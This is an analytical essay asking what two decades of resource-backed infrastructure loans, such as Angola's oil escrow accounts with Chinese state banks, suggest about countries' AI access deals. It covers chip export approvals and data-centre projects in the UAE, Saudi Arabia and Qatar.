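# What resource-for-infrastructure loans predict for countries' AI access deals

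## What resource-for-infrastructure loans are, and what an AI access deal sells

A resource-backed loan is a loan to a government or state company that the borrower repays in natural resources or from the income they produce, or secures with them. Since the early 2000s, governments in Africa and Latin America have used such loans to get roads, dams and railways years before their own budgets could have paid for them. When the money goes to named public works, often built by the lender's own contractors, the loan is part of a resource-for-infrastructure deal.

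An AI access deal is an agreement by which a country obtains chips, data centres, computing capacity or the use of AI models from a foreign company or government. The country receiving these, the host country, may offer energy, minerals, data or guaranteed purchases in return, which makes the deal resemble a resource-for-infrastructure loan. The loans have two decades of results and AI access deals have hardly any, so the loans' record could help predict how the AI deals will turn out. How much it can predict depends on how similar the two kinds of deal are, and the use of the word "infrastructure" for both is little evidence of similarity.

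### How a country pledges its resources

Mihalyi, Adam and Hwang (2020) wrote *Resource-Backed Loans* for the Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI), a non-profit concerned with how countries manage oil, gas and mineral wealth. The World Bank's later work starts from the paper's definition, which covers three forms of resource-backed loan.

The simplest form is repayment in kind. In 2015 the commodity trader Trafigura lent the Republic of Congo $550 million, to be repaid with nine or ten cargoes of oil. Repayment from resource income is more common: the state sells its oil or copper and puts the proceeds towards the debt. When Angola borrowed $2 billion in 2004 from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state bank, the agreement required the monthly proceeds of 10,000 barrels a day to go into an offshore account to repay the loan. In the third form, the resource asset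 itself is the collateral, which the creditor may take if the borrower does not pay. Zimbabwe put up platinum deposits in 2006 for a $200 million loan to buy farm equipment. Mihalyi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) describe these cases in *Resource-Backed Loans in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a World Bank paper, and rarely found lenders taking deposits still in the ground as collateral. Subsoil rights make poor collateral because, as Mihalyi and colleagues remark in the NRGI study, they are hard to value, open to political and legal challenge, and of little use to a lender without the government's help.

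Some agreements fix repayment as a quantity of the resource and others as a sum of money, and the difference matters when prices change. If a country repays a $2 billion loan by shipping a constant 10,000 barrels of oil a day, repayment takes about five and a half years at $100 a barrel and about eleven at $50, ignoring interest.

Some lenders want the resource itself. Traders such as Trafigura, for example, lend to secure cargoes. But the Chinese company that supplied Zimbabwe with $110 million of rural electrification equipment had no evident tobacco business. It took tobacco revenue as security because it wanted a payer it could rely on.

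The definition also requires the borrower to spend the loan on something other than the project that generates the repayment. A loan that opens a copper mine and is repaid from the copper is ordinary project finance, so NRGI excludes it. In a resource-backed loan, the country pledges something separate from what it buys, so repayment doesn't depend on the purchase turning out well. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found this separation across Chinese state lending generally. More than 60% of the secured lending it examined relied on collateral unrelated to the loan's stated purpose, and the lenders seldom took the infrastructure itself as collateral.

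The resource-for-infrastructure deal adds a construction contract and, in its fullest version, a mining or oil licence. *Resource Financed Infrastructure* (Halland, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2014) describes a deal in which a government licenses a company to develop a deposit and a bank opens a credit line against the government's share of the future revenue. The bank pays the construction firm directly as the work proceeds. The mining company starts sending the government's share to the bank only after the mine has recovered its capital costs, often a decade or more later. The infrastructure has to be unrelated to the mine, so a railway from pit to port does not count, and it belongs to the government or to a partnership between the government and private investors.

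The best-known case is Sicomines, a copper and cobalt venture that the Congolese state miner Gécamines formed in 2008 with a group of Chinese companies. China Eximbank provided $3.2 billion to develop the mine and $3 billion for public works, with the mine's profits to repay both. Only the public works money is a resource-backed loan under NRGI's definition. South Korea's export-import bank copied the model in 2011, when it agreed to finance water pipelines in Kinshasa in exchange for development rights at the Musoshi copper mine.

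### From guano to the commodity boom

Peru did something close to this in the nineteenth century. It had defaulted in 1826 on the bonds that paid for its war of independence, and the main European exchanges would not list new bonds from a state in default. European farmers then began using guano, or seabird droppings, as a fertiliser. Peru had deep deposits of it on its coastal islands, which the state owned. In 1849 Peru settled with its creditors and assigned them half of its guano income, according to Vizcarra (2011), *Guano, compromisos creíbles y el pago de la deuda externa peruana*. A British merchant house, Anthony Gibbs and Sons, sold the guano in Britain and used the proceeds to service the debt. Over the next twenty-five years Peru changed government fourteen times, ten of them after a civil war or an uprising. Yet for most of that time its bond yields were about as low as those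 of Brazil and Chile, the most stable states in the region. Vizcarra attributes this to the money coming in outside Peru's jurisdiction, through a firm that London investors trusted.

Peru then borrowed on its reputation to build railways. Three loans between 1869 and 1872 raised its foreign debt from £10 million to £33 million, and in December 1875 it defaulted on all of it. The bondholders took over the railways in 1890. NRGI's dataset excludes bonds, so it would not include Peru, but the economics are the same.

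In a second precedent, Indonesia's state oil company, Pertamina, pledged oil exports to foreign banks to fund a steel mill and housing, among other things, and stopped paying in 1975. In Angola, Standard Chartered, BNP Paribas and other commercial banks lent against oil in the 1980s and 1990s, and the government used some of the money to fight its civil war. China Eximbank followed the same practice in 2004 when it lent Angola money for reconstruction. As commodity prices climbed, other resource-rich governments took similar loans, mostly from Chinese state banks.

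These borrowers had few alternatives. Ecuador turned to China after defaulting on its sovereign debt in 2008. In Africa, Halland and colleagues point out, investors were more willing to take risks on mines and oilfields than on infrastructure. Foreign direct investment in the continent rose from $10 billion in 2000 to $50 billion in 2012, with billions going into mines and oilfields even in very difficult places. Meanwhile, Africa needed an estimated $93 billion a year for infrastructure, more than double what was being spent. By pledging future mineral income, a government could use investors' interest in its minerals to borrow for roads. The loans also had a political attraction, since voters would see the road while the ministers who had signed for it were still in office.

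Price is a weaker explanation for these loans. In *Resource-backed loans*, Atkins quotes Trafigura's finance chief, who said in 2020 that advances against oil or metal cost a state company much less than issuing a bond. But Mihalyi and colleagues (2022) compared 19 of the African loans with similar unsecured ones and found that the resource-backed loans carried somewhat higher interest on average. They also acknowledge that some of the loans might not have been made without the collateral, in which case they should be compared with no loan at all.

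### What fifty-two loans can and cannot show

Most general claims about these loans rest on the NRGI study. Mihalyi and colleagues identified 52 loans, worth $164 billion in total, signed between 2004 and 2018 by 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. African governments and state companies signed 30 of them, worth $66 billion, and Latin American ones signed 22, worth $98 billion. Two Chinese state banks, China Eximbank and the China Development Bank, made 38 of the loans and supplied 77% of the money. Commodity traders made seven, other Chinese state companies made four, and the remaining three came from South Korea's export-import bank, the Nigerian government and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Oil backed 43 of the 52 loans.

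The total should be treated with caution because it counts promised loans. Venezuela accounts for $59 billion of it, and a 2017 agreement with Guinea accounts for another $20 billion, though the researchers doubted that Guinea had drawn much of that money. The World Bank team reviewed the African loans again in 2022 and arrived at $46.5 billion, probably in part because it counted what lenders had paid out on large credit lines where that figure was available.

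The dataset is a good record of who lent to whom, and against what. It also shows what governments intended to do with the money. They earmarked over 90% of it for capital spending, which includes oilfields and refineries as well as roads. Each documented case is also useful as proof that something can happen, even when nobody knows how often it does.

The dataset cannot isolate the effect of the loans because it has no comparison group. Ten of the 14 countries ran into serious debt trouble after commodity prices crashed in 2014, but an oil-dependent country would have lost income that year however it had borrowed. Measuring what the loans added would require a comparison with similar exporters that did not take them. The 2022 paper has a comparison group only for interest rates. The NRGI team also did not test whether the loans paid for extra public works or for works that governments would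 have financed anyway.

Another difficulty is that the list contains only loans that left a public trace. It also grew out of two databases of Chinese lending, so the Chinese share may be too high and the traders' share too low. I think the list also overrepresents loans that went badly. The Republic of Congo disclosed its state oil company's debts to traders only when it had trouble servicing them, and a loan that the company had quietly repaid would have been less likely to be noticed.

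Of the 51 loans to countries with a score on NRGI's index of how well states govern their oil, gas and mining, 33 went to countries rated poor or failing. Brazil and Ghana are the only borrowers rated satisfactory. A bad outcome in this group may come from the loan, the government that took it, or both, and we cannot tell which from the data. Because the record includes so few well-governed countries, a prediction for a well-governed host country has to rest on an argument about how such deals lead to their outcomes.

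The newer dataset from Gelpern and colleagues is much larger, with 620 loans worth almost $420 billion to 57 countries between 2000 and 2021. It covers every kind of collateral but only Chinese state lenders, so it is better evidence of how lenders secure their loans than of how borrowers fare.

### Four things an AI access deal may sell

Unlike a road, "AI access" is at least four separate things, and sellers have reason to blur the differences. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) document how companies now market "sovereign" AI factories, clouds and language models to governments, and they warn that this lets the sellers define what sovereignty means. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited industry groups to put together "full-stack" export packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications (*Department of Commerce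 Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). A government that signs for such a package may own some parts of it but can only use others.

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) divides sovereign AI into data, compute, models and norms. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. These categories are too coarse for reading a contract, because a country can acquire compute in three quite different ways.

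A country can buy chips and own them outright, once the exporting country's government has granted any permission its export controls require. The chips keep working for years, but newer ones soon do more with the same electricity, so an owner who wants to keep up has to buy again. Credits from Chinese state lenders in the World Bank sample mostly ran for between 8 and 25 years. A country that bought chips on such terms could still be paying for them long after it had replaced them.

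A country can have a data centre built on its own soil. The building, its cooling and its grid connection last for decades and cannot be taken away. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 projects outside the United States and found private, public and mixed ownership in similar numbers. The owner may not be the operator. American companies operated 18% of the projects and 48% of the total by investment value, while domestic operators ran 11% by value. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so both shares of value are rough. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) emphasises operational control, the ability to observe a system and act on it within local policy. By that standard, a country could own the building and still lack the control it thought it was buying.

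The host country can rent computing capacity. The provider, the company that supplies the service, keeps the machines, and the host gets a contract for a quantity of use over a set period, with nothing left when the period ends. The machines may be outside the host country. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud chips in which a handful of states have most of the advanced capacity and many others have no significant capacity, a "Compute Desert".

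Finally, a country can obtain permission to use a model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the trained parameters, and users can send requests and receive answers only while the contract runs and the developer maintains the service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the parameters. The country can keep its copy indefinitely under the licence that came with it, but it needs chips to run the model, and the copy does not improve over time.

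### Where the two deals match

Yew and colleagues compare AI with twentieth-century oil concessions. They concede that the analogy is weak in one respect, because foreign oil companies came to buy the host's resource, whereas AI companies come to sell their own. This objection has less force against resource-for-infrastructure deals, in which the host always both sold a resource, such as oil, and bought infrastructure, such as roads. In an AI access deal, AI takes the place of the roads. The harder problem is that half of what such a deal may sell is a service, which has no real equivalent in the older deals.

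| Part of the deal | Resource-for-infrastructure deal | AI access deal |
|---|---|---|
| What the host gives | Oil, minerals or the income from them | Energy, minerals, data or guaranteed purchases |
| Money up front | A loan from a state bank or trader | No match where the host simply buys or rents |
| Right to exploit a deposit | A mining or oil licence, in barter deals | No match; access to national data comes nearest |
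| Long-lived works on national soil | Roads, dams, railways; the state or a public-private partnership owns them | Data-centre building and grid connection; ownership varies |
| Equipment that dates quickly | Vehicles and farm machinery, in a few loans | Chips, if the host buys them |
| Capacity for a fixed term | No match | Rented compute; the provider keeps the machines |
| Use of something the seller keeps | No match | A closed model, for as long as the contract and the service last |
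| A copy the host keeps | No match | An open-weight model |
| Export permission from the supplier's government | No match | A licence, where export controls apply |

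## How lenders secure repayment from a country's exports

When a government stops paying a foreign lender, the lender can seize very little, because most of what a state owns lies inside its own borders. Peru's creditors avoided this problem in the nineteenth century by having a British merchant house sell the guano and pay them out of the proceeds. Chinese state banks do something similar with oil, copper and cocoa, but use a bank account instead of a merchant to collect the proceeds and repay the loans.

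### From the cargo to the account

The account is usually an escrow account, a restricted bank account that receives pledged income and from which a creditor can take its repayment first. Gelpern and colleagues obtained some of the agreements that govern these accounts and worked out how they fit together.

When an African government borrows from China Eximbank to build roads, its state oil company can provide the security. The oil company signs a contract to sell oil to a Chinese state importer, often for ten to thirty years. The bank, the government, the oil company and the importer then agree that the importer will pay for the oil into a revenue account, usually in China. In the standard version, all the importer's payments under the contract go into this account, so the money may never enter the borrowing country.

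The borrower also puts cash into a reserve account before the bank releases any of the loan. An account agreement sets the minimum balance, as a fixed sum or a multiple of the next instalment. Equatorial Guinea, for example, must keep the equivalent of 30% of its outstanding debt to China Eximbank in one account and its next half-yearly payment in another. If a balance falls below the minimum, the lender may be able to declare a default even if the borrower has made every payment on time.

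If the government misses an instalment, a lender that holds its deposits can generally deduct what it owes without going to court, a right called set-off. In a 2010 account agreement, Ecuador acknowledged that the China Development Bank (CDB) could deduct sums due under that agreement "or any other agreement" between them. An account that Ecuador opened for one loan therefore protected CDB on all its loans to Ecuador. Gelpern and colleagues identified where the account was held for 306 loans. It was at a bank chartered in China for 79% of these loans, and at the lender itself, either China Eximbank or CDB, for 74%.

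The borrower receives only the income left after the lender's requirements are met. Under the account agreement for Kenya's Mombasa–Nairobi railway, the state railway company could draw on its own freight income only when both accounts held their minimum balances and China Eximbank had approved its spending plan. The surplus may also stay restricted for a long time, because the same income often secures later loans and is free only when the borrower has repaid them all. Nearly half of the secured lending in the study, by value, shared its collateral with another loan.

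### Angola's oil account

China Eximbank first tried this design in Angola. Under the $2 billion agreement of 2004, the finance ministry borrowed for a series of separate projects, while the state oil company, Sonangol, sold oil to Unipec, China's largest state-owned oil buyer. Revenue from these sales secured the borrowing for every project. China Eximbank used the design again in Equatorial Guinea, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia in 2006, and China Development Bank used its own version in Venezuela in 2007.

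CDB later became Angola's largest creditor. In 2012 it lent Sonangol $1 billion for nine years, secured by the company's income from oil exports to China, according to AidData's *CDB provides $1 billion loan to Sonangol to support its development efforts*. AidData, which published the Gelpern study, is a research lab at William & Mary, an American university. In December 2015, when oil prices were low, CDB agreed to lend the government $15 billion over twelve years, partly to recapitalise Sonangol.

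According to AidData, CDB protected the 2015 loan in three ways. Sonangol assigned the bank its rights under an oil sales contract, so CDB could collect from the buyer. CDB also took a charge over the account the buyer paid into, and it required a minimum of about $1.5 billion in a separate reserve account. When oil rose above $60 a barrel, Angola had to deposit more. A lender has good reason to want this, since an oil exporter can save most easily when prices are high, but it also meant that the finance ministry couldn't spend part of any windfall.

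The arrangement was loosened when Angola came under financial pressure. Angola had a three-year pause in its debt payments to China during the pandemic, and when payments resumed in 2023 they worsened an economic downturn and a fall in the currency, according to Macao News (2024). In May 2024 CDB agreed to release money from the escrow account to pay interest on the loan. AidData estimates that the reserve account held nothing in 2022, $1.5 billion in 2023 and 2024, and $2 billion in 2025.

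The 2025 figure is the latest estimate, but a rough one. *Angola 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) regular review of the economy, reports that Angola was still drawing on its escrow accounts in 2025 to help close a financing gap, under terms revised in late 2023. The balance may have been lower by December. Angolan officials nevertheless told the IMF that they counted a foreign escrow balance among their reserves against a fall in oil prices.

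Two billion dollars is a large sum for Angola to set aside. It equals a quarter of the principal that the government repaid on its foreign debt in 2025, which was $8.0 billion according to the Republic of Angola's *Publication of Base Offering Circular Supplement* (2026). It is also about five times the $0.4 billion in usable cash that the IMF says the government held at its central bank. In October 2025, Angola sold bonds at an average yield of about 10%. At that rate, keeping $1.5 billion in reserve costs about $150 million a year, less any interest the account earns.

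Angola now relies less on pledged oil. The IMF reports its loans to Angola as a share of all external debt and as a share of external debt without collateral. Comparing the two shares implies that secured loans fell from about 23% of all external debt in 2023 to about 13% in 2025. In February 2026, Sonangol was negotiating a $4.8 billion Chinese loan for a refinery at Lobito with no oil as collateral, according to Africanews' *Angola's Sonangol in talks with China for $4.8 billion refinery loan* (2026). The talks alone are weak evidence, but a loan on those terms would suggest that Angola had to pledge oil earlier because it was in a weaker position, and that a borrower can outgrow this requirement.

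### How common the practice is

To find out whether many other countries had borrowed as Angola did, Gelpern and colleagues started with AidData's existing record of Chinese loans and grants. They selected the loans to governments and state companies, along with other loans that carried a public guarantee. They then coded by hand how each loan was secured, drawing on more than 12,000 sources, including bond prospectuses, audit reports and the contracts themselves. The work took nearly four years, according to AidData's *Out of public sight, China's state-backed lenders secure priority repayment* (2025).

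They counted a loan as secured if the lender had either a formal legal claim on an asset or practical control of an account or a stream of payments. Including practical control matters because more than 70% of the lending secured on revenues relied on it without a formal claim, and a search of public collateral registers would have missed most of that lending.

By this definition, the study's 620 secured loans, worth $418 billion in 2021 dollars, made up 46% of what Chinese state lenders committed to public borrowers in developing countries between 2000 and 2021. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted a loan as unsecured unless they had documents showing otherwise. CDB secured 68% of its lending, while China Eximbank secured 23%.

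Bank deposits backed 84% of the secured lending by value, land and buildings 5%, and equipment 3%. These shares overlap because one loan can have several kinds of collateral. Most of the lending relied on collateral unrelated to the project, but income from the project itself, such as airport fees or electricity payments, helped secure 34%.

The researchers also found actual account balances for 14 countries, most of them poor commodity exporters. On average, the cash in these accounts equalled 24% of a country's annual payments on all its public foreign debt, or 5% of government revenue. These figures leave out accounts with undisclosed balances, so they understate the totals for those 14 countries. It is unknown whether the 14 resemble the other borrowers.

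Borrowers may also fail to do what their contracts require. Once repayments on the Kenyan railway loans had begun, the railway company was supposed to keep $500 million across its two accounts. It had $288 million in June 2020 and $193 million in June 2022. As far as Gelpern and colleagues could tell, China Eximbank did not demand early repayment or use any other contractual remedy. Kenya's accounts were unusual because they were at a Kenyan bank that the government partly owned, which left the lender with less control than CDB had over Angola's.

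### Why lenders prefer cash to the road

Infrastructure is poor security for a loan, so Chinese banks have seldom taken it, despite warnings that China would seize ports and power grids from countries in default. A repossessed road would be hard to sell. A dam is valuable only to someone who can run it and collect from its customers, and a foreign bank that took over a port would also face a political fight. Some of the physical assets that Chinese banks did accept could be moved out of the country. For example, China Development Bank took a mortgage on three Boeing 787s for a loan to an Uzbek state bank.

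Cash has none of these problems, and it is useful long before a default. The lender can track the borrower's exports by watching the account, and it can withhold the surplus to press the borrower for what it wants. It also doesn't have to wait for the new railway to make money, because revenue from oil that is already flowing will repay the loan.

This last advantage has a drawback for the borrower. A bank that expects repayment from oil has less reason to check whether the railway's economic return justifies building it. The World Bank and the IMF have warned about this problem.

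The case for a pledge is that it lets a government borrow when others refuse to lend to it. In 2004 Angola had only recently come out of a civil war and lacked a reputation as a reliable borrower, but it could offer an account of oil money as security. Consistent with this, Chinese lenders used collateral more often in countries with weak institutions and poor credit. They secured 66% of their lending to public bodies without an explicit government guarantee, compared with 28% of their lending to central governments. Secured loans were not always expensive, since almost half were on concessional terms, meaning easier than the market's.

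But a lender with more bargaining power would also demand more security from a weak borrower, even if it would have lent without it, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Gelpern and colleagues find it difficult to say whether borrowers benefit overall. The argument seems strongest for a first loan to a country with no other source of finance. It is weaker for the tenth loan on the same oil, because the earlier pledges already give other lenders a reason to stay away and complicate any later debt crisis.

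### What could replace the oil in an AI deal

Security matters only to someone who has put in money before being paid. A provider that rents out computing capacity by the month risks little, because it can stop the service when the host stops paying. A bank that lends a government the money for ten thousand chips risks a great deal, as does a company that builds a data centre for a single state customer. Such creditors would want security they can value, seize and resell, as the Chinese banks had with oil.

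| What the host offers | Can a creditor value it? | Can it seize it? | Can it resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral sales | Yes, where the mineral has a market price | Yes, if the buyer pays into an account the creditor controls | Yes |
| Power supply | Yes, by contract | Hardly; the host runs the grid | Only where lines reach another buyer |
| Data | Poorly | Only with a copy, which it then keeps | Perhaps, but the host can sell the same data |
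| Guaranteed purchases | Yes, at face value | No, unless the host deposits cash first | Yes, at a discount for the risk |

Mineral sales come closest to oil as a source of repayment, provided that the mine is already producing. In 2018 Ghana agreed with Sinohydro, a Chinese state construction company, on up to $2 billion of roads and other works. Ghana would pay for them from exports of refined bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but it had no bauxite refinery. The contracts gave it about three years before payments began, and by April 2025 construction had not started on any of the planned refineries. The finance ministry still owed the money. A government that offers a chip supplier the income from a lithium mine that has not opened would take the same risk.

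An AI deal would also need someone to buy the minerals. In the Chinese loans, 95% of the buyers under the long-term sales contracts were Chinese state companies, so the same state usually controlled both the bank and the importer that paid into the bank's account. An American AI company has no use for copper ore, so it would have to bring in a trader or manufacturer willing to commit for years and pay the creditor directly. This is possible, since commodity traders already make such arrangements for their own loans, but it adds a party with its own terms. The host may also have already pledged its best exports to someone else.

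Electricity is a good way to pay for AI because a data centre can use the power locally and the two sides can agree on a price. But it is poor security for a loan, since the creditor can't ship the power abroad if the host defaults. The creditor can claim what other customers pay for electricity, but they usually pay in local currency, which Chinese lenders rarely accepted. For Ghana's Bui dam, China Eximbank first took income from cocoa exports as security, and added the dam's electricity sales only once the dam was working. Power exported for dollars under a long contract would be much closer to oil as security.

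Data fails as collateral for a different reason. Collateral works because the borrower loses it by defaulting and gets it back by repaying. Once a health ministry has given a provider a copy of its patient records, the provider can't meaningfully return them, since nobody can be sure that no other copy exists and a model may already have been trained on them. The host has lost the same thing whether it repays or defaults. The handover is therefore a payment, and the host should price it as one. The host can still withhold next year's records, which gives it leverage over the provider but doesn't give the creditor anything to seize.

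A third party could hold a sealed copy of the data and release it to the creditor on default. The creditor would still struggle to value the data, and the release would mainly harm the people in the records, so the threat might put little pressure on the government to repay.

The remaining option is a guaranteed purchase, or take-or-pay commitment, in which the government promises to pay for a fixed quantity each year even if it uses less. The amount owed is easy to calculate, and a provider can transfer the claim to a bank, as Sinohydro did with its claims on Ghana. But the promise comes from the same government whose ability to pay is in doubt. Kenya's port authority made such a commitment to the railway, agreeing to send a minimum amount of freight or pay for the shortfall. Gelpern and colleagues read the clause as creating an ordinary unsecured debt between two state bodies. By mid-2024,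 the railway company was about $1.29 billion behind on its payments to the Kenyan treasury.

A purchase guarantee becomes security when the government backs it with cash, and escrow accounts would most likely enter AI deals this way. A provider could ask the government to keep six months of computing fees in a bank abroad and top up the account from oil sales or taxes. Although the contract would look like a service agreement, the deposit would work much like Angola's reserve account for the finance ministry.

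The chips themselves could also serve as collateral because, like the Uzbek airliners and unlike a road, they can be moved and sold. But they lose value faster than airliners, and a creditor would have to get them out of the host country and perhaps obtain an export licence before selling them. A lender that relied on chips would want its money back within a few years. A host country with neither dollar exports nor cash to set aside would therefore probably have to take a short loan or rent from a provider that keeps the machines.

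## What countries give and get in current AI deals

The largest AI access deals so far are with Gulf states that can pay for their own chips without a loan but need the American government's permission to import them. Angola pledged oil because it was short of money, whereas the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has promised to invest in the United States on top of paying for what it buys.

Without a loan, it is harder to tell what a country gave for what it got. Angola's contracts tied oil deliveries to a sum of money. In the AI deals, two governments often sign several documents in the same week, and observers infer that one was given in exchange for another. They may be right, but a host country that relied on this inference could not cite a clause if the other side failed to do its part.

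The documents also differ in legal force. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the signatories intend without legally binding them. An export licence allows a company to ship chips to a named buyer but does not require anyone to sell them. A change to the export rules is legally binding, but the government that made it can reverse it without the host country's consent.

### Energy, land and capital

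During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. G42, an Abu Dhabi-backed AI company, leads the consortium building it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is for a computing cluster called Stargate UAE. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

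Besides land and power, the UAE offers capital. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the country's commitment to the United States at $1.4 trillion, centred on AI. Emirati companies and funds are buying American chips for use in the region while helping to finance data centres and power supply in the United States. G42 is piloting a system that shows American officials in real time who is using its chips. Chinese banks could similarly monitor a borrower's exports by holding its account, but G42 agreed to the monitoring voluntarily, according to Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official.

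The evidence that the UAE got chips in return for investment comes largely from one unnamed official. The Commerce Department issued its first licences for Nvidia chips under the partnership in the autumn of 2025. The official said it did so after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a "reciprocal amount" in the United States (The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, 2025). If the official was right, the UAE did exchange investment for chips, but outsiders can't work out the price because the official didn't give the value of either.

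In November 2025 the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts. With the same number of chips per megawatt, the full campus would hold about 1.75 million, fifty times as many. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. By May 2026 the UAE had received what its ambassador called a first batch, but the size of that batch was not disclosed.

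Two months later the UAE got almost everything it had asked for. On 14 July the Commerce Department moved it into the export-control category that includes long-standing NATO allies, which removed the need for a licence. G42 can now buy as many chips as it can afford and find for sale, without the conditions placed on earlier shipments.

It is unclear what the United States received for this. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an American law and policy journal, found no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concession over its ties with China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's standing as a defence partner, and the UAE had vocally supported the United States in its war with Iran. The United States may therefore have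 issued the rule more to reward an ally than to get anything in return through the AI partnership.

Just Security also notes that, before the November approvals, the UAE's national security adviser had spent $500 million on a share of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had set up with the family of his Middle East envoy. The purchase is another possible explanation for the approvals, though the timing does not prove that it influenced them. Without published terms, it is hard to choose among the explanations.

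The war has since disrupted the UAE's side of the deal. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the country, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was replacing its single campus, planned for ten square miles of desert, with smaller and better protected sites. Reuters relied on six anonymous sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

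Construction at the campus has continued nonetheless. G42's data-centre company has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned total and less than half of the 500 megawatts that the UAE Embassy said would come online in 2026.

The war also makes Gulf energy less valuable to offer in a deal. Before it began, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States, according to a model that two of the Just Security analysts published. They then applied fairly mild wartime assumptions of a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under these assumptions, returns in the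 UAE were likely to fall below American ones. An oil exporter at war can still sell a cargo at the world price if the tanker gets out, but a country that sells its electricity through data centres has to persuade someone to put billions of dollars of equipment within range of missiles.

Saudi Arabia has less in writing. On 18 November 2025, its foreign minister and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that includes the supply of advanced chips, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US say Strategic AI Partnership includes advanced semiconductor supply* (2025). Saudi Arabia contributes land, energy and a convenient location for data centres that would serve the region and beyond, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025). The White House calls the document a memorandum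 of understanding. It had no details to give when reporters asked, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025).

The next day Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. A few hours later the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000, about 6% of that number. Humain had received at least some of them by December 2025, and the country's government services reportedly use the new hardware.

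In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced another programme of around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with large-scale deployment to start in mid-2027 (Hancock, 2026, *Does the Nvidia turmoil spell trouble for the Gulf's AI ambitions?*). The programme is smaller than the previous year's authorisation, so something besides export permission may also be holding Humain back. Permission still matters, though, because the July rule covered only the UAE.

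Qatar has the most specific promise of the three. In November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Only 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

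The announcement presents the chip deal as following a 2025 economic partnership with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, but it doesn't make either deal a condition of the other. The chips come with security conditions covering physical access, remote access and checks on customers. The department will allow up to 300,000 chips, but Qatar still has to find sellers and pay them.

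### Minerals agreements signed alongside

News of a US–Qatar framework on critical minerals, covered in *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework* (Fitzgerald, 2026), came on the same day that the Commerce Department announced Qatar's chips. A year earlier, Saudi Arabia had signed a minerals framework on the same day as its AI memorandum. Despite the timing, the documents contain little evidence that these countries are getting AI partly in exchange for minerals.

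The two Saudi texts have different signatories. The Saudi energy minister and the US secretary of the interior signed the minerals framework, which covers uranium, metals and permanent magnets, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic framework to strengthen supply chains* (2025). Minerals cooperation would also be worthwhile to both countries without AI access, because Saudi Arabia gains an industry and the United States a supplier. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, the US Department of War is working with the Saudi mining company Maaden and the American company MP Materials on a rare earth refinery in Saudi Arabia, which would supply manufacturers in both countries.

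Saudi Arabia had also signed paired documents earlier, in May 2025, when it agreed one memorandum with the United States on energy, which mentions AI projects, and a separate one on minerals, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Strengthen Alliance*. Ministries tend to save up agreements for state visits and sign them in a batch, so signing two together is weak evidence that one was given in exchange for the other.

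Qatar likewise signed an agreement and a memorandum of understanding covering AI and critical minerals, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026). Qatar is more likely to contribute money than ore, because it has no large mining industry and Gulf governments have been trying to invest along the minerals supply chain.

No public agreement, including the American minerals agreements with Kazakhstan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, is known to promise AI access in return for minerals. Both countries have deposits large enough to make such a trade plausible. An unpublished side agreement might exist, but in the older resource-for-infrastructure loans, the contracts themselves included the pledge of oil or copper because the lender needed to enforce it.

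Pax Silica comes closest to combining minerals and AI in one arrangement. The United States launched the group in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries initially signed its founding declaration, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington. The declaration is a framework for cooperation and does not allocate chips to members in proportion to what they mine.

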